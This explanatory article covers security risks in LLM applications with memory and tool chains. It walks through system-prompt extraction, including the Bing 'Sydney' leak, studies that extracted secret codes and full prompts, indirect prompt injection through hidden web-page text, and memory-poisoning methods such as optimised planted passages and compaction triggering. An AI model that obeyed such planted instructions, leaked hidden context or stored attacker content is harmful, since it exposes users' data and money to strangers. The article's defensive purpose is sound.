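# Security and denial-of-service risks in LLM systems with memory and chained calls

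## How does an LLM application use context, memory and chained calls?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts how a given text continues. Developers use these models to build chat assistants, coding tools and customer-service systems. A model alone can only produce text, so the application adds other components, mainly a memory that outlasts one conversation and tools that act on the world, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a payment form. Both additions give an attacker more to exploit. These systems are known to leak developers' private instructions, but many security practitioners worry more about false content that stays in the memory and requests that make the system use computing time or money without limit.

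A company might give its staff an LLM office assistant that reads email and web pages, remembers each employee's preferences and books travel. When an employee, Ana, asks for a hotel near a conference in Lisbon, the assistant uses her preference for quiet rooms and her firm's limit of €180 a night to choose its answer. The underlying model has not retained any of these details since her last visit.

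### What the model reads

OpenAI's developer documentation describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless". Nothing carries over inside the model from one call to the next, so the application must rebuild the context each time. For Ana's request, it assembles the system prompt (instructions the developer places before the user's text in every model call), descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far, any retrieved documents, the stored memories about her and the results of earlier tool calls. Ana sees only her own messages and the replies, and everything else the model reads is hidden context.

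OpenAI can also store the conversation on its own servers, so a developer can send an identifier instead of the transcript. The model still processes the earlier text on each call, and OpenAI still bills it as input.

Models process text in tokens, fragments that are often a little shorter than an English word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process in one call, including its output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification page for the company's flagship model as of September 2026, lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens and a maximum output of 128,000. It lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

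### Reading, writing and the key-value cache

That difference in price is probably due largely to how the hardware does the work. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) divides a call into two phases. During prefill, the model processes the prompt in one or a few passes, handling many tokens in parallel. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it. To avoid recomputing those earlier tokens at every step, the server keeps intermediate results for each of them in GPU memory. Engineers call these results keys and values, and they call the store the key-value (KV) cache. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares the cache to a private notebook for each sequence of text, which grows by one entry per token and which the GPU rereads in full for every token it generates.

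The notebook takes up a lot of room. Li and colleagues give its size in bytes as

2 × L × H × D × S × b

where L is the number of layers in the model, H the number of key-value heads (units in each layer that look back over earlier text), D the length of the list of numbers that each head stores for a token, S the number of tokens and b the bytes per number. The 2 is there because keys and values take separate space. For a model built like Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, L is 80, H is 8, D is 128 and b is 2, which comes to about 320 KiB per token. A prompt of 128K tokens then needs roughly 40 GiB, half the memory of an 80 GiB H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, and the model's own weights need space as well. A hundred simultaneous requests of 32K tokens each approach 1 TiB. Compression and selective deletion shrink these figures, though they complicate the serving system and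 can cost some quality.

To generate an answer of T tokens after a prompt of S tokens, the GPU reads T × S + T(T − 1)/2 cached positions in total, so the amount of reading grows faster than the cache. A long answer on top of a long context therefore requires the most reading. The user may see very little of that answer, because reasoning models write out hidden reasoning before they reply. In a sample response in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens, and the company says that a hard problem can take tens of thousands. These tokens occupy the context window, and OpenAI bills them at the output rate. If the model reaches the developer's output limit while it is still reasoning, the developer pays for those tokens and may receive no visible answer.

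Prompt caching reduces the cost of sending the same text repeatedly. The provider stores the keys and values for a prompt's opening text, or prefix, and reuses them when a later call begins with exactly the same text. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the ordinary input price to write a prefix into the cache for half an hour and, on most of its recent models, a tenth of the ordinary price to read it back. At those rates, using the same prefix in ten calls costs 2.15 times as much as processing it once, compared with ten times as much without the cache.

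Because the match must be exact, changing one word near the top of the prompt makes the provider reprocess everything after it. An assistant that places Ana's memories above her conversation history loses the discount on that history whenever it adds a memory mid-conversation. The discount covers only input. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the cache has no effect on how the model generates its output.

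### Three ways to remember

Persistent memory is information that an application stores in one session and supplies to the model in later ones. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, reduce it to a writer W and a retriever R. The writer looks at the user's input U and adds entries to the memory bank M:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

In a later session, with new input U′, the retriever selects entries from the bank and the model G produces its answer y from both:

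y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The input U includes any document or web page that the user attached, so a stranger may have written part of what the writer W receives. Common designs differ in what they use as W and in how much R returns.

Pulipaka and colleagues list ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among the assistants that give the model a memory tool. In the exchange described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model calls the tool to view a directory of memory files, and the application returns the list. The model then calls the tool to open one of the files, and the application returns its contents as a tool result. Later the model can have the application create, edit or delete a file in the same way. Anthropic's interface also adds an instruction to the system prompt to check this directory before doing anything else. For Ana, the model would open a file of travel preferences before looking at any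 hotels.

Other applications use a separate memory manager, such as Mem0, to write memories. After the main model answers Ana, the manager extracts whatever seems worth keeping from the exchange. In later sessions, the system typically retrieves the entries closest in meaning to her new question. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that the manager works asynchronously. The main model has already processed any hostile content by the time the manager runs, so there is no chance to apply a defence in real time.

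In the simplest arrangement, the application loads every stored memory at the start of a session. This is reasonable for twenty lines about one employee, but the memories use tokens in every call, and any false entry is loaded in every session. Anthropic recommends reading memories on demand to keep the context focused on the task, although its pattern for long software projects comes close to loading everything, since the agent starts each new session by reading a progress log and a checklist of features.

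Memories can hold more than facts about a user. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish factual memory from experience memory, which records past actions and their outcomes, and procedural memory, which holds sets of steps that the system loads and follows when a matching task comes up. They consider procedural memory the more damaging target because its contents directly govern what the system does.

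### One task, four calls

An agent is an LLM that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Ana's hotel booking takes four passes through that loop. The token counts below are invented but plausible, and they exclude hidden reasoning.

| Call | Text added since the previous call | Input tokens | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt, tool descriptions, memories, Ana's request | 5,400 | A request to search her mailbox for the conference |
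| 2 | That request and the organiser's email | 6,500 | A request to open the hotel page that the email links to |
| 3 | That request and the text of the page | 14,600 | A request to book a quiet room at €165 |
| 4 | That request and the booking confirmation | 15,000 | A reply to Ana |

The model uses the mailbox and the booking site only through the application. It writes a request in an agreed format, and the application carries out the request with the permissions Ana has granted and adds the result to the text for the next call. Because each call includes everything before it, the model processes 41,500 input tokens for a task whose full record is about 15,000 tokens long, and the gap widens with every further call.

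*Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) measured agent workloads whose average ratio of input to output ranged from 53.9 to 559.8. Most of that input was text from earlier calls, and the ratio for newly added input was only 1.5 to 7.3. The cache served between 84.6% and 99.5% of the input, which is a large part of why such agents are affordable. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, on its coding agent, notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the context window. One remedy is compaction, which replaces a long history with a model-written summary. The application may then store that summary as a memory.

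### One sequence of tokens

By the third call, the context holds text from the developer, Ana, the conference organiser, the memory store and whoever wrote the hotel's page. Dash and colleagues describe what the model receives as "a single flattened token sequence". Applications mark where the system prompt ends and where a tool result begins, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are themselves tokens in the sequence, and nothing enforces the model's learned tendency to follow them. Dash and colleagues add that when several sources share one context, a model cannot reliably tell which source a given passage came from.

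*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets the input as an instruction. LLMs have no equivalent. The NCSC argues that a model does not distinguish between data and instructions, since there is "only ever 'next token'", so it may never be possible to mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

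Indirect prompt injection exploits this gap. The attacker hides instructions in outside content, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Suppose the hotel's page contains a passage, invisible in a browser, that tells any AI assistant to find invoices in the reader's mailbox and send them to an outside address. The passage enters Ana's session at call 3. If the model treats it as part of the task, its next output is a mailbox search, which the application runs like any other. Ana has typed nothing unusual and has never seen the page. The passage also stays in the history, so it could take effect at any later call.

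An attack through planted text often fails. Pulipaka and colleagues built an automated search for effective attack text, which learned from failed attempts, including some where the model ignored the planted text or treated it as untrusted document content. According to the NCSC, a developer can make a model less likely to obey a hostile page but cannot rule it out. In an assistant without memory, the page's influence normally ends with the session. Ana's assistant has memory, so the page may also leave an entry there, by one of the four routes that Dash and colleagues identify, and that entry can affect a booking months later, even after the page is gone.

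### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers classify damage by the property it violates. One such property is confidentiality, which means that information reaches only people entitled to it. The assistant breaches confidentiality when it reveals its system prompt to a user, and far more seriously when it sends Ana's invoices to a stranger.

Integrity means that information stays accurate and that only authorised parties can change it. A false memory that Ana prefers a certain booking site violates integrity even if no secret leaves the company. This damage is hard to notice because the assistant keeps working and its answers sound as well informed as before.

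Availability means that the system responds when its legitimate users need it. One conversation with a huge context can reduce availability for others because its KV cache occupies GPU memory they could use. Requests also share processing time. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) describes how a long prefill can block decoding for other requests on the same GPU, so that answers already under way stall without warning. Servers reduce this effect by splitting the prompt into chunks and alternating between prefill and decoding. An operator can also buy enough capacity to remove the delays, in which case the attack raises the operator's bill without Ana and her colleagues noticing anything.

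## How much harm does a leaked system prompt do?

A leaked system prompt usually does little damage on its own. It can do a lot of damage if it contains a password, if personal data leaks with it, or if the application relies on the model to enforce a rule that protects money. Developers have to plan for a leak in any case, because outsiders have been extracting hidden instructions since the first mass-market chatbots.

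### Sydney

Microsoft unveiled a chatbot for its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. According to the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, a Stanford University student named Kevin Liu extracted the chatbot's system prompt the next day. He told it to disregard its earlier instructions and asked what was written at the beginning of the document. Neowin's *The new Bing chatbot is tricked into revealing its code name Sydney* (2023) reports that Bing Chat replied that it could not ignore its instructions, then revealed them, starting with its code name, Sydney.

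The rules for Microsoft's chatbot that the software developer Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog are mostly dull. They covered how the chatbot should introduce itself and barred it from writing jokes or poems for influential politicians. The chatbot was also not to disclose the name Sydney, and it was to refuse requests for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent". The leak embarrassed Microsoft, but nothing in the rules would have given Liu access to an account or a database.

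### Why an order of secrecy fails

Bing Chat's model processed the hidden prompt and Liu's messages as one continuous document, according to an Ars Technica report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. A model has to read its instructions to follow them, and it can repeat anything it reads. An operating system can let a program use a file without letting the user open it, but an LLM has no such permission system. It processes an instruction to keep the prompt secret only as more text alongside the prompt.

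Training a model to rank the system prompt above the user works best on the kinds of requests the developers anticipated, so attackers try others. They may ask for a translation or a paraphrase, which looks like an ordinary language task. Some pose as an auditor with a right to see the text, and others spread the request over several messages that each seem harmless. Blocking one wording doesn't block the others. Liu's original request had stopped working by that Friday, but he told Ars Technica he would be very surprised if Microsoft had done more than slightly adjust a content filter.

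### One secret, 363 models

Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested how widespread the weakness is across 363 models. These were all the text models on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies through one interface, after duplicates were removed. Each model received a short system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it, including through poetry, translation, riddles or games. An AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and steered by a researcher then tried to talk each model into giving up the code. An attempt counted as a success only if the exact code appeared in a reply.

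The agent got the code from 296 models, or 86% of those that could be tested. Another 50 did not reveal it, and the remaining 17 could not be tested, for instance because they produced only audio. The models that revealed the code included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google has since followed with newer versions.

After the main run, the agent also captured the code from four models released later, bringing the total to 300. Of these captures, 170 involved a language other than English, including 119 that involved French. A random code has no French equivalent, which is probably why translation leaves it unchanged. The agent tried a translation request on the whole catalogue first and then dropped each model that revealed its code, so later techniques were tested only on the harder cases. The high count for French therefore doesn't show that it is the best language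 for an attack.

"Eight in ten" is the share of models that failed at least once under persistent attack, not the share of attempts that worked. The agent kept returning to the models that had resisted, and in one unattended run of about five and a half hours it succeeded against 59 more. Serpa and colleagues also caution that a model might be less likely to reveal a credit-card number than a meaningless string, and that an untried technique might work on the 50 models that never failed. For a developer deciding whether to put a password in a prompt, even one success matters, because the attacker can keep the password.

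### Whole prompts

A code of 16 characters is a small target. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, went after complete system prompts, using a coding agent that picks from 28 hand-written strategies. Half of them use a single message and half use a sequence of messages. Before each attempt the agent gives every strategy s a score:

UCB(s) = r̄ₛ + c √(ln N / nₛ)

Here r̄ₛ is the strategy's success rate so far, nₛ is the number of times the agent has tried it, N is the total number of attempts and c is √2. The second term raises the scores of strategies the agent has tried less often. After 16 attempts, a strategy that worked in four of eight tries scores 1.33, while one that failed on its only try scores 2.35, so the agent tries the second one again.

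With 20 attempts per model, the agent succeeded on all 41 commercial models in the study. This result is weaker than it sounds because the true prompts were unknown, so the researchers counted an extraction as successful when repeated attempts and different strategies produced similar text. A model can consistently describe instructions it never received, and about a quarter of these models named the wrong company as their developer.

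The study provides firmer evidence from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was running on Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic has since released newer models. When asked directly, Claude Code disclosed 6,973 tokens of its instructions. Its subagents, the specialised helpers to which it delegates work, refused at first but disclosed theirs when Claude Code used the extraction strategies on them. The researchers compared one recovered prompt with a version others had obtained by decompiling the software package, and the two scored 0.94 for similarity of meaning. Anyone able to unpack the software could therefore have read that prompt without persuading a model to reveal it.

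Zheng and colleagues also tested defences on four frontier models whose prompts they knew. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the quality of the extracted text by only 6.0%. A longer instruction that described the known attack techniques reduced it by 18.4%. Neither reduction is large enough to justify putting a secret in the prompt.

Long system prompts are harder to extract. For *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) assembled 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity, from personas of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000. An older extraction method recovered less as the prompts grew longer and more structured. It also did worse when the application showed only the final answer and hid the model's reasoning and tool calls, as many agents do.

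ExtraHerO, a method for extracting system prompts, starts from a template of what an agent's prompt usually contains, such as a role, tools, working steps and safety rules. It recovers one part at a time and uses each part to make the next question more specific. It recovered prompts more faithfully than earlier methods did on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model several generations old, and on six agents that operate phones, websites and computers. A complex prompt therefore slows an attacker down but offers no lasting protection.

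Word-overlap scores for these copies can be misleading, because a copy can share most of its words with the original and still be useless. In one example from the study, the original instruction is to open a user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. A false copy that tells the agent to refuse both tasks scores 59.11 on BLEU, a common measure of word overlap, while a version that keeps the meaning in different words scores 2.54.

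### OWASP's argument

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an open community that publishes lists of common software risks, gave leaked system prompts their own entry in its 2025 list for LLM applications. But the entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, states that "disclosure of the system prompt itself does not present the real risk".

OWASP attributes the risk to two design mistakes that exist before the prompt leaks. One is storing credentials in the prompt. A developer may include the key to a paid service so that the model can use it. Anyone who extracts the key can then run up charges from their own computer, bypassing all the application's checks. The developer can instead keep the key in the application's code, which adds it when carrying out the model's request. Ana's assistant can book a hotel this way without the model reading the key.

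The other mistake is letting the model decide who may do what. If the prompt says that only managers can see salary records, an employee who persuades the model that she is a manager gets the records. Keeping the rule secret does not fix this, since she can guess it. OWASP notes that people can work out many of a system's restrictions by using it and watching what it refuses. It recommends enforcing permissions in ordinary code, which gives the same result every time and leaves a record that auditors can check. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends using separate agents, each with only the privileges its task requires.

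### A bank chatbot with a $5,000 limit

OWASP gives the example of a bank chatbot whose system prompt includes a transfer limit of $5,000 a day per customer. It warns that an attacker who learns the limit could exceed it, but that depends on where the bank enforces the limit.

Suppose the bank's server enforces the limit. An attacker extracts the prompt, invents a story about an emergency and convinces the chatbot to transfer $9,000. The application passes the model's request to the server, which adds up the day's transfers, finds that the total would exceed $5,000 and rejects the request regardless of what the chatbot was told. The leak reveals the limit, which the bank may well print in its terms and conditions. A thief who has taken over a customer's account might use it to steal exactly $5,000 without triggering a rejected transfer, but this is a small advantage.

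If the limit exists only in the prompt and the server accepts whatever amount the model sends, the same emergency story may be enough, because only the model's judgement prevents the transfer. The attacker may not even need a story, because a new conversation contains no record of earlier transfers unless the application supplies the day's total. A customer could move $15,000 by sending $5,000 in each of three separate chats, with the model following its instructions in all of them.

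That customer never needed to see the prompt. Knowing its exact wording would save an attacker some trial and error, but the bank could lose the money even if the prompt stayed secret. Serpa and colleagues describe a similar problem at a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, in 2023. A user told the dealership's sales chatbot to agree with anything the customer said, and the chatbot then accepted $1 for a new Tahoe as a "legally binding offer". The vendor took the chatbot down.

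The two banks could use the same prompt. The first could publish it with almost no harm, while the second needs to move the check to its server whether or not the prompt has leaked. OWASP's argument is sound in this case, though its warning about the $5,000 figure applies only to the second bank.

### What an attacker gains from a leak

Even if disclosure is not the real risk, it sometimes helps an attacker considerably. Whoever hid instructions in the hotel's web page had to guess whether Ana's assistant could search a mailbox. An attacker who had read the assistant's tool descriptions would know which tools exist, what they are called and what information each one expects, and could write instructions that use them correctly.

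Leaked rules help attackers in a similar way, especially when the rules contain exceptions. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model that answers sensitive questions in detail once the user has established an educational purpose. An attacker who knows this can claim such a purpose in the first message. The Claude Code instructions that the researchers recovered forbid destructive commands without an explicit request, so an attacker who has read them knows to make a planted instruction look like an explicit request.

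ExtraHerO's evaluation includes a measure of this help, which Li and colleagues call adversarial utility. It is the success rate of a later attack when the attacker has the extracted prompt, minus the success rate without it. If planted instructions worked in 20% of attempts before the leak and 35% afterwards, the adversarial utility would be 15 percentage points. On this measure, ExtraHerO improved on earlier extraction methods by an average of 6.0% for the chatbot and 30.5% for the agents. These figures compare extraction methods, so they do not show the full benefit of having a prompt over having none, but they suggest that accurate copies help an attacker more than poor ones, particularly against agents, whose prompts describe tools and procedures.

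Prompts also have commercial value. A company may spend months refining the instructions that make its product useful, and Li and colleagues argue that a competitor could use an extracted prompt to reproduce much of the service at almost no cost. They measured how closely the copies matched the originals and how similarly the two behaved, but they did not measure lost revenue.

Outsiders have collected the system prompts of Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products in public GitHub repositories. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, which suggests that it does not regard them as an important commercial secret. A small company whose product is mainly a good prompt for another company's model has more to lose from a leak.

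Leaks are most clearly serious when the hidden context includes personal data. In 2024 the security firm PromptArmor reported that a message planted in a public channel of the workplace chat service Slack could make its AI assistant leak data from a victim's private channels through a malicious link. An attacker in such a case wants the retrieved messages and has little interest in the developer's instructions, and leaking those messages does harm without a second attack.

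Persistent memory increases this exposure. Besides preferences like Ana's, an assistant might store a medical condition that affects an employee's travel. Showing Ana her own memories reveals nothing she should not know, but a stranger who reads them could learn where she will be staying next week.

### From system prompt to hidden context

OWASP (2026) released the next edition of its LLM Top 10 in August 2026, and the entry on system prompt leakage became LLM08:2026, "Hidden Context Exposure". The entry now covers all hidden context, including tool descriptions and retrieved policy text, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account that quotes the document.

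Invicti reports that the new entry presents exposure as amplifying other risks. An attacker who knows the application's rules can make prompt injection more precise, and one who knows what tools it has can find more ways to misuse an agent's permissions. But even a precise instruction to delete a customer's file fails if the agent has no permission to delete files. The 2025 entry already acknowledged that leaked information could assist other attacks, so the new edition extends the earlier argument.

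Severity now ranges from informational to critical. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training company's guide to the entry, rates a leak as informational if the context contains no secrets and no logic that affects security. It rates a leak as critical if the context contains credentials or the application relies on secrecy to control access, and the attacker can then extract large amounts of data or gain higher privileges in a connected system. According to Invicti, leaks that let an attacker run code on somebody else's computer are also critical.

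SecureFlag describes three leaks that show how much the contents matter:

- A support chatbot's prompt contains the code for its premium customers and the name of the agent that serves them. An attacker uses both to pose as a premium customer.
- A prompt or tool description contains the key to an outside service, and the attacker uses the key elsewhere.
- An attacker obtains only the names and parameters of the tools. No credential leaks and no rule fails, but the attacker now has specific targets for later attempts.

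The first leak does harm only because the application accepts a customer code as proof of identity, which is the same mistake as the bank's prompt-only limit. The second gives the attacker immediate access. The third grants no access but raises the odds of a later attack, and a developer can reduce that risk by showing the model only the tools the current task needs.

The advice on this risk has changed less than its name. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with the OWASP project, advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover hidden context, keep credentials out of it and never use it as the only control on access. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* says the aim is to design systems so that disclosure has little effect on security.

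That aim is achievable for instructions and credentials but harder for memories. A developer can move a password out of the context because the model never needs to read it, but the assistant can't choose a quiet room for Ana unless it reads that she wants one. For personal data, the developer has to control whose sessions load each memory, how much of it each task receives, and where the assistant can send text.

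### A publication test

A developer can turn all this into one question: if this context were published today, what could an attacker do that was impossible yesterday? To answer it, the developer needs the complete text that the application sends to the model, including tool descriptions and samples of retrieved documents and memories. The system prompt alone would leave out much of what matters. Applied to the bank and to Ana's assistant, the question gives these answers:

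| Item in the hidden context | What publication would newly allow | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on tone and format | Nothing harmful | Leave them in place |
| A $5,000 limit that the server enforces | Almost nothing | Leave it in place |
| A $5,000 limit that exists only in the prompt | Less guesswork, since customers could already exceed it | Move the check to the server |
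| The key to a paid service | Use of the service from any computer at the owner's expense | Replace the key and keep the new one in the application's code |
| Tool names and parameters | Better-aimed attacks, but no new permissions | Show fewer tools and restrict what each can do |
| Ana's stored memories | Anyone could read about her travel and her employer | Load them only in her sessions and restrict where the assistant can send text |

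The third row shows that an application can be unsafe even when the answer is "nothing". Publishing a limit that exists only in the prompt gives users no new ability, because the bank was already exposed. The test measures only the harm a leak would add, so a developer also has to ask what a user could persuade the model to do while the prompt remains secret. An application that does well on both questions may still be at risk if it loads a memory that a stranger wrote.

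## How does hostile text get into memory and act later?

A stranger can change what Ana's assistant remembers without her password or access to the memory store. Publishing a page that she later asks the assistant to read may be enough. This attack, called memory poisoning, causes a system to store false or hostile content that influences later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user prefers to forward outgoing invoices to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the preference may also forward every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

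### Writing, retrieval and use

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security firm Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Text near the bottom, hidden from human readers, presents a company called ABC Travel Support as the official emergency booking provider. The assistant saves this to memory as a useful fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends ABC Travel Support.

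The notation that Pulipaka and colleagues use for memory breaks this scenario into steps. Suppose Ana asks for a summary of the page in March. Her input U has two parts, her question q and the attached document d, so U = (q, d). The attacker has added a passage to the page, which turns d into

d* = d ⊕ P(m)

Here m is the false memory the attacker wants to plant, P(m) is the passage designed to make the assistant store it, and ⊕ means inserting the passage into the page. The memory can be one bland sentence about a booking provider, while the passage contains whatever wording gets that sentence stored. Pulipaka and colleagues looked for a single template P that works with many documents and many false memories, so that an attacker doesn't have to design each page from scratch.

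After the March session, the writer W adds its entries to Ana's existing memories, so the bank becomes M′ = M ∪ W(U, M). Some systems also merge or rewrite entries, which can put poison inside an entry that used to be harmless, so Yang and colleagues allow for this in their tests.

In April, Ana asks what to do about her cancelled flight. The assistant answers this new input U′ with y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)), using what the retriever R selects from the memory bank M′. The page from March is no longer in the context.

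The attack succeeds only if it passes three stages. The writer must store the false memory (m ∈ W(U, M), where ∈ means "is among"), the retriever must select it for the later question (m ∈ R(U′, M′)), and the answer must serve the attacker's purpose instead of Ana's. Researchers measure these stages as a write rate, a retrieval rate among stored memories and a use rate among retrieved ones. Multiplying the three gives the end-to-end success rate. With invented rates of 80%, 50% and 60%, the attack would work in 24% of attempts.

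An attempt to plant hostile text in memory can fail because many systems change text before storing it. They typically drop whatever seems unimportant, split unrelated statements into separate entries and reword the rest. Wang, Chen and Yang (2026), in *MemPoison*, criticise earlier attacks for ignoring this. Names tend to survive the rewording, so Wang and colleagues make their planted text resemble a name and tie it to the false claim in one coherent statement. Yang and colleagues classify what remains in memory as exact, transformed or fragmented. An entry recording only that ABC Travel Support exists would be a fragment and might do no harm.

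Retrieval often depends on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The system compares the embedding of Ana's question with those of her memories and picks the closest. An attacker does not know her exact question but can guess its subject. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore draw up a list of likely questions and reword the false memory to maximise its average similarity to them:

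(1/n) × Σ sim(e(m), e(qᵢ))

Here, e turns a text into its embedding, sim measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and n is the number of questions qᵢ on the list. A second model rejects any rewording that changes the meaning of m. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) use a similar score and suggest grouping a public collection of emails by topic to find out what office workers are likely to ask.

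Some designs make retrieval almost automatic. HERMES, an open-source agent from Nous Research, places a snapshot of its memory in the system prompt at the start of every session, so a false entry reaches the model even if Ana's question has nothing to do with travel. OpenClaw, another open-source agent, loads memories only when the model calls a search tool.

The model may still ignore the entry or prefer other evidence in its context. Pulipaka and colleagues found that poisoned memories worked best when they looked like useful background for the task, because the model could act on them while appearing to do what the user asked. Ana would get help with her cancelled flight and have little reason to question where the recommendation came from. Other poisoned memories might make the assistant disclose private information, secretly report on her activities or act outside its intended role.

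Changes that help hostile text pass one stage can also make it fail another. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, point out that the attacker must get a single piece of text through all three stages. Adding words from likely questions helps retrieval but can weaken the false claim, so the memory writer doesn't store it. The writer may also remove words that would have matched a later question. In tests of four published attacks on four memory systems, editing for retrieval lowered the write rate by 12.1 percentage points, and the writer's changes lowered the retrieval rate by 15.2 points.

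### Four channels into memory

Dash and colleagues divide the reasons the writer W can act into four channels, according to what triggers the write and what determines the stored content.

| Channel | What triggers the write | What determines the content | Example in Ana's office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that orders the assistant to remember something | The instruction itself | A shared document orders the assistant to record that Ana skips two-step login |
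| Standing retention policy | Any content the assistant reads during a task | The model's judgement of what the policy covers | The assistant decides that the name of an emergency booking provider is worth keeping |
| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The compaction prompt and the model's summary | A claim from a web page ends up in the summary of a long planning session |
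| Experience turned into a procedure | A new workflow, a recovery from an error, a correction by the user or a completed task | The model's judgement that the steps are reusable | The assistant saves the steps of an expense claim, including an upload to an outside site |

Dash and colleagues call the explicit instruction a direct write because the assistant stores what the text specifies. The model still has to treat a passage in a document as a legitimate instruction. In the other three channels, the model infers what to store, so the attacker has to influence what it infers.

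A standing retention policy is a line in the system prompt that instructs the assistant to save certain information, such as anything relevant or important. The assistant checks each email and page it reads against this policy, so an attacker can get text into memory by making it seem to qualify, even if nobody mentions memory. The attacker doesn't need to know the policy's exact wording, because most such policies cover similar information.

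Compaction follows a different schedule, starting when the history reaches a set length or the session ends. The model then chooses what to include in the summary from the whole session, so text from a web page that Ana opened an hour earlier can take up space that would otherwise go to her own instructions. If the application stores the summary, a claim from that page can become part of the assistant's record of her work.

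In the experience channel, the outcome of a task triggers the write to memory. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to file an expense claim, and it follows an online guide that includes uploading her receipts to a conversion site. The claim goes through, so the assistant saves the steps for next time. The attacker owns the conversion site and receives more receipts with every later claim. If Ana had asked the assistant to save the steps, Dash and colleagues would count this as an explicit instruction, because her request would have triggered the write.

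### Nine weaknesses in three layers

Attackers can exploit these channels because of nine weaknesses, which Dash and colleagues group by where they arise. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data or tell which source a passage came from. A sentence in a document can therefore work as a memory command, and the model may give a stranger's claim as much weight as Ana's own words.

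Two more weaknesses come from prompt design. Retention policies are often vague, and an instruction to save "important" information applies to a false notice about company travel as much as to a true one. Compaction prompts usually don't require the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones, so it condenses everything in the context based only on how important it seems.

The remaining five lie in the architecture:

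- The application stores whatever the model decides to write, without checking it first.
- User messages, retrieved documents, tool results and old memories share one context, where any of them can influence a write.
- Outside content can set off compaction by its length.
- The application saves new procedures without inspecting them.
- An agent that refines its own procedures can strengthen a hostile step.

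An outsider can partly control when compaction happens. Suppose Ana's assistant compacts its history at 100,000 tokens and her session has reached 70,000. A 35,000-token document takes the total past the limit, and compaction begins while the planted claim is still in the context. The attacker cannot see how full her context is, but they can estimate the limit from how the product behaves and make the document longer to improve their chances. HERMES compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, fewer than 400 words of English, so even a short document can trigger compaction.

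Self-refinement makes a poisoned procedure harder to remove. The agent treats every step that ran without an error as a success and builds its next revision around it. After a few expense claims, later steps may depend on files from the attacker's conversion site. Deleting the upload step would break the procedure, so an automatic error check would tend to keep that step.

The nine overlap somewhat. Dash and colleagues describe the failure to inspect procedures as structurally equivalent to the failure to check other writes, but list it separately because procedures control what an agent does. A shared context would also matter less if models could keep track of where text came from. The three layers are still useful to developers, who can tighten a vague retention policy by editing a prompt but must write code to check entries before storing them. Only better training could improve a model's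 ability to recognise the source of text, and most application developers don't train the model they use.

### Commands, facts and false experience

Dash and colleagues derive six classes of attack from these weaknesses. Explicit command insertion plants an instruction to store something, often worded as a user preference or as what should happen "from now on". Conditional command insertion delays the instruction until the user gives a common reply, such as saying yes to a question. For example, Ana might say yes to what looks like a routine question about a policy and cause the assistant to record an exemption she never asked for.

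In salience-driven compaction poisoning, the attacker repeats a claim several times, either word for word or in paraphrases scattered through a document. A model writing a summary tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so it keeps the claim while dropping other material.

In policy-conformant fact injection, the attacker states something false as if it were ordinary information, without giving any instructions. The false statement may be about the world, such as a company's network policy, or about the user. In false precedent insertion, the attacker invents a record of an earlier task, including the approach and a successful outcome, so that the agent stores it as experience and repeats the approach later. Skill-procedure insertion adds a hostile step to a task that the agent then saves as a procedure.

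The two attacks through past experience can start from almost the same text. Dash and colleagues illustrate both with a log of a software set-up that fetched its configuration from an outside address. If the agent stores the log as a memory of past work, the log serves as a false precedent. If the agent turns the log into a procedure, it runs the hostile step automatically whenever a similar task comes up.

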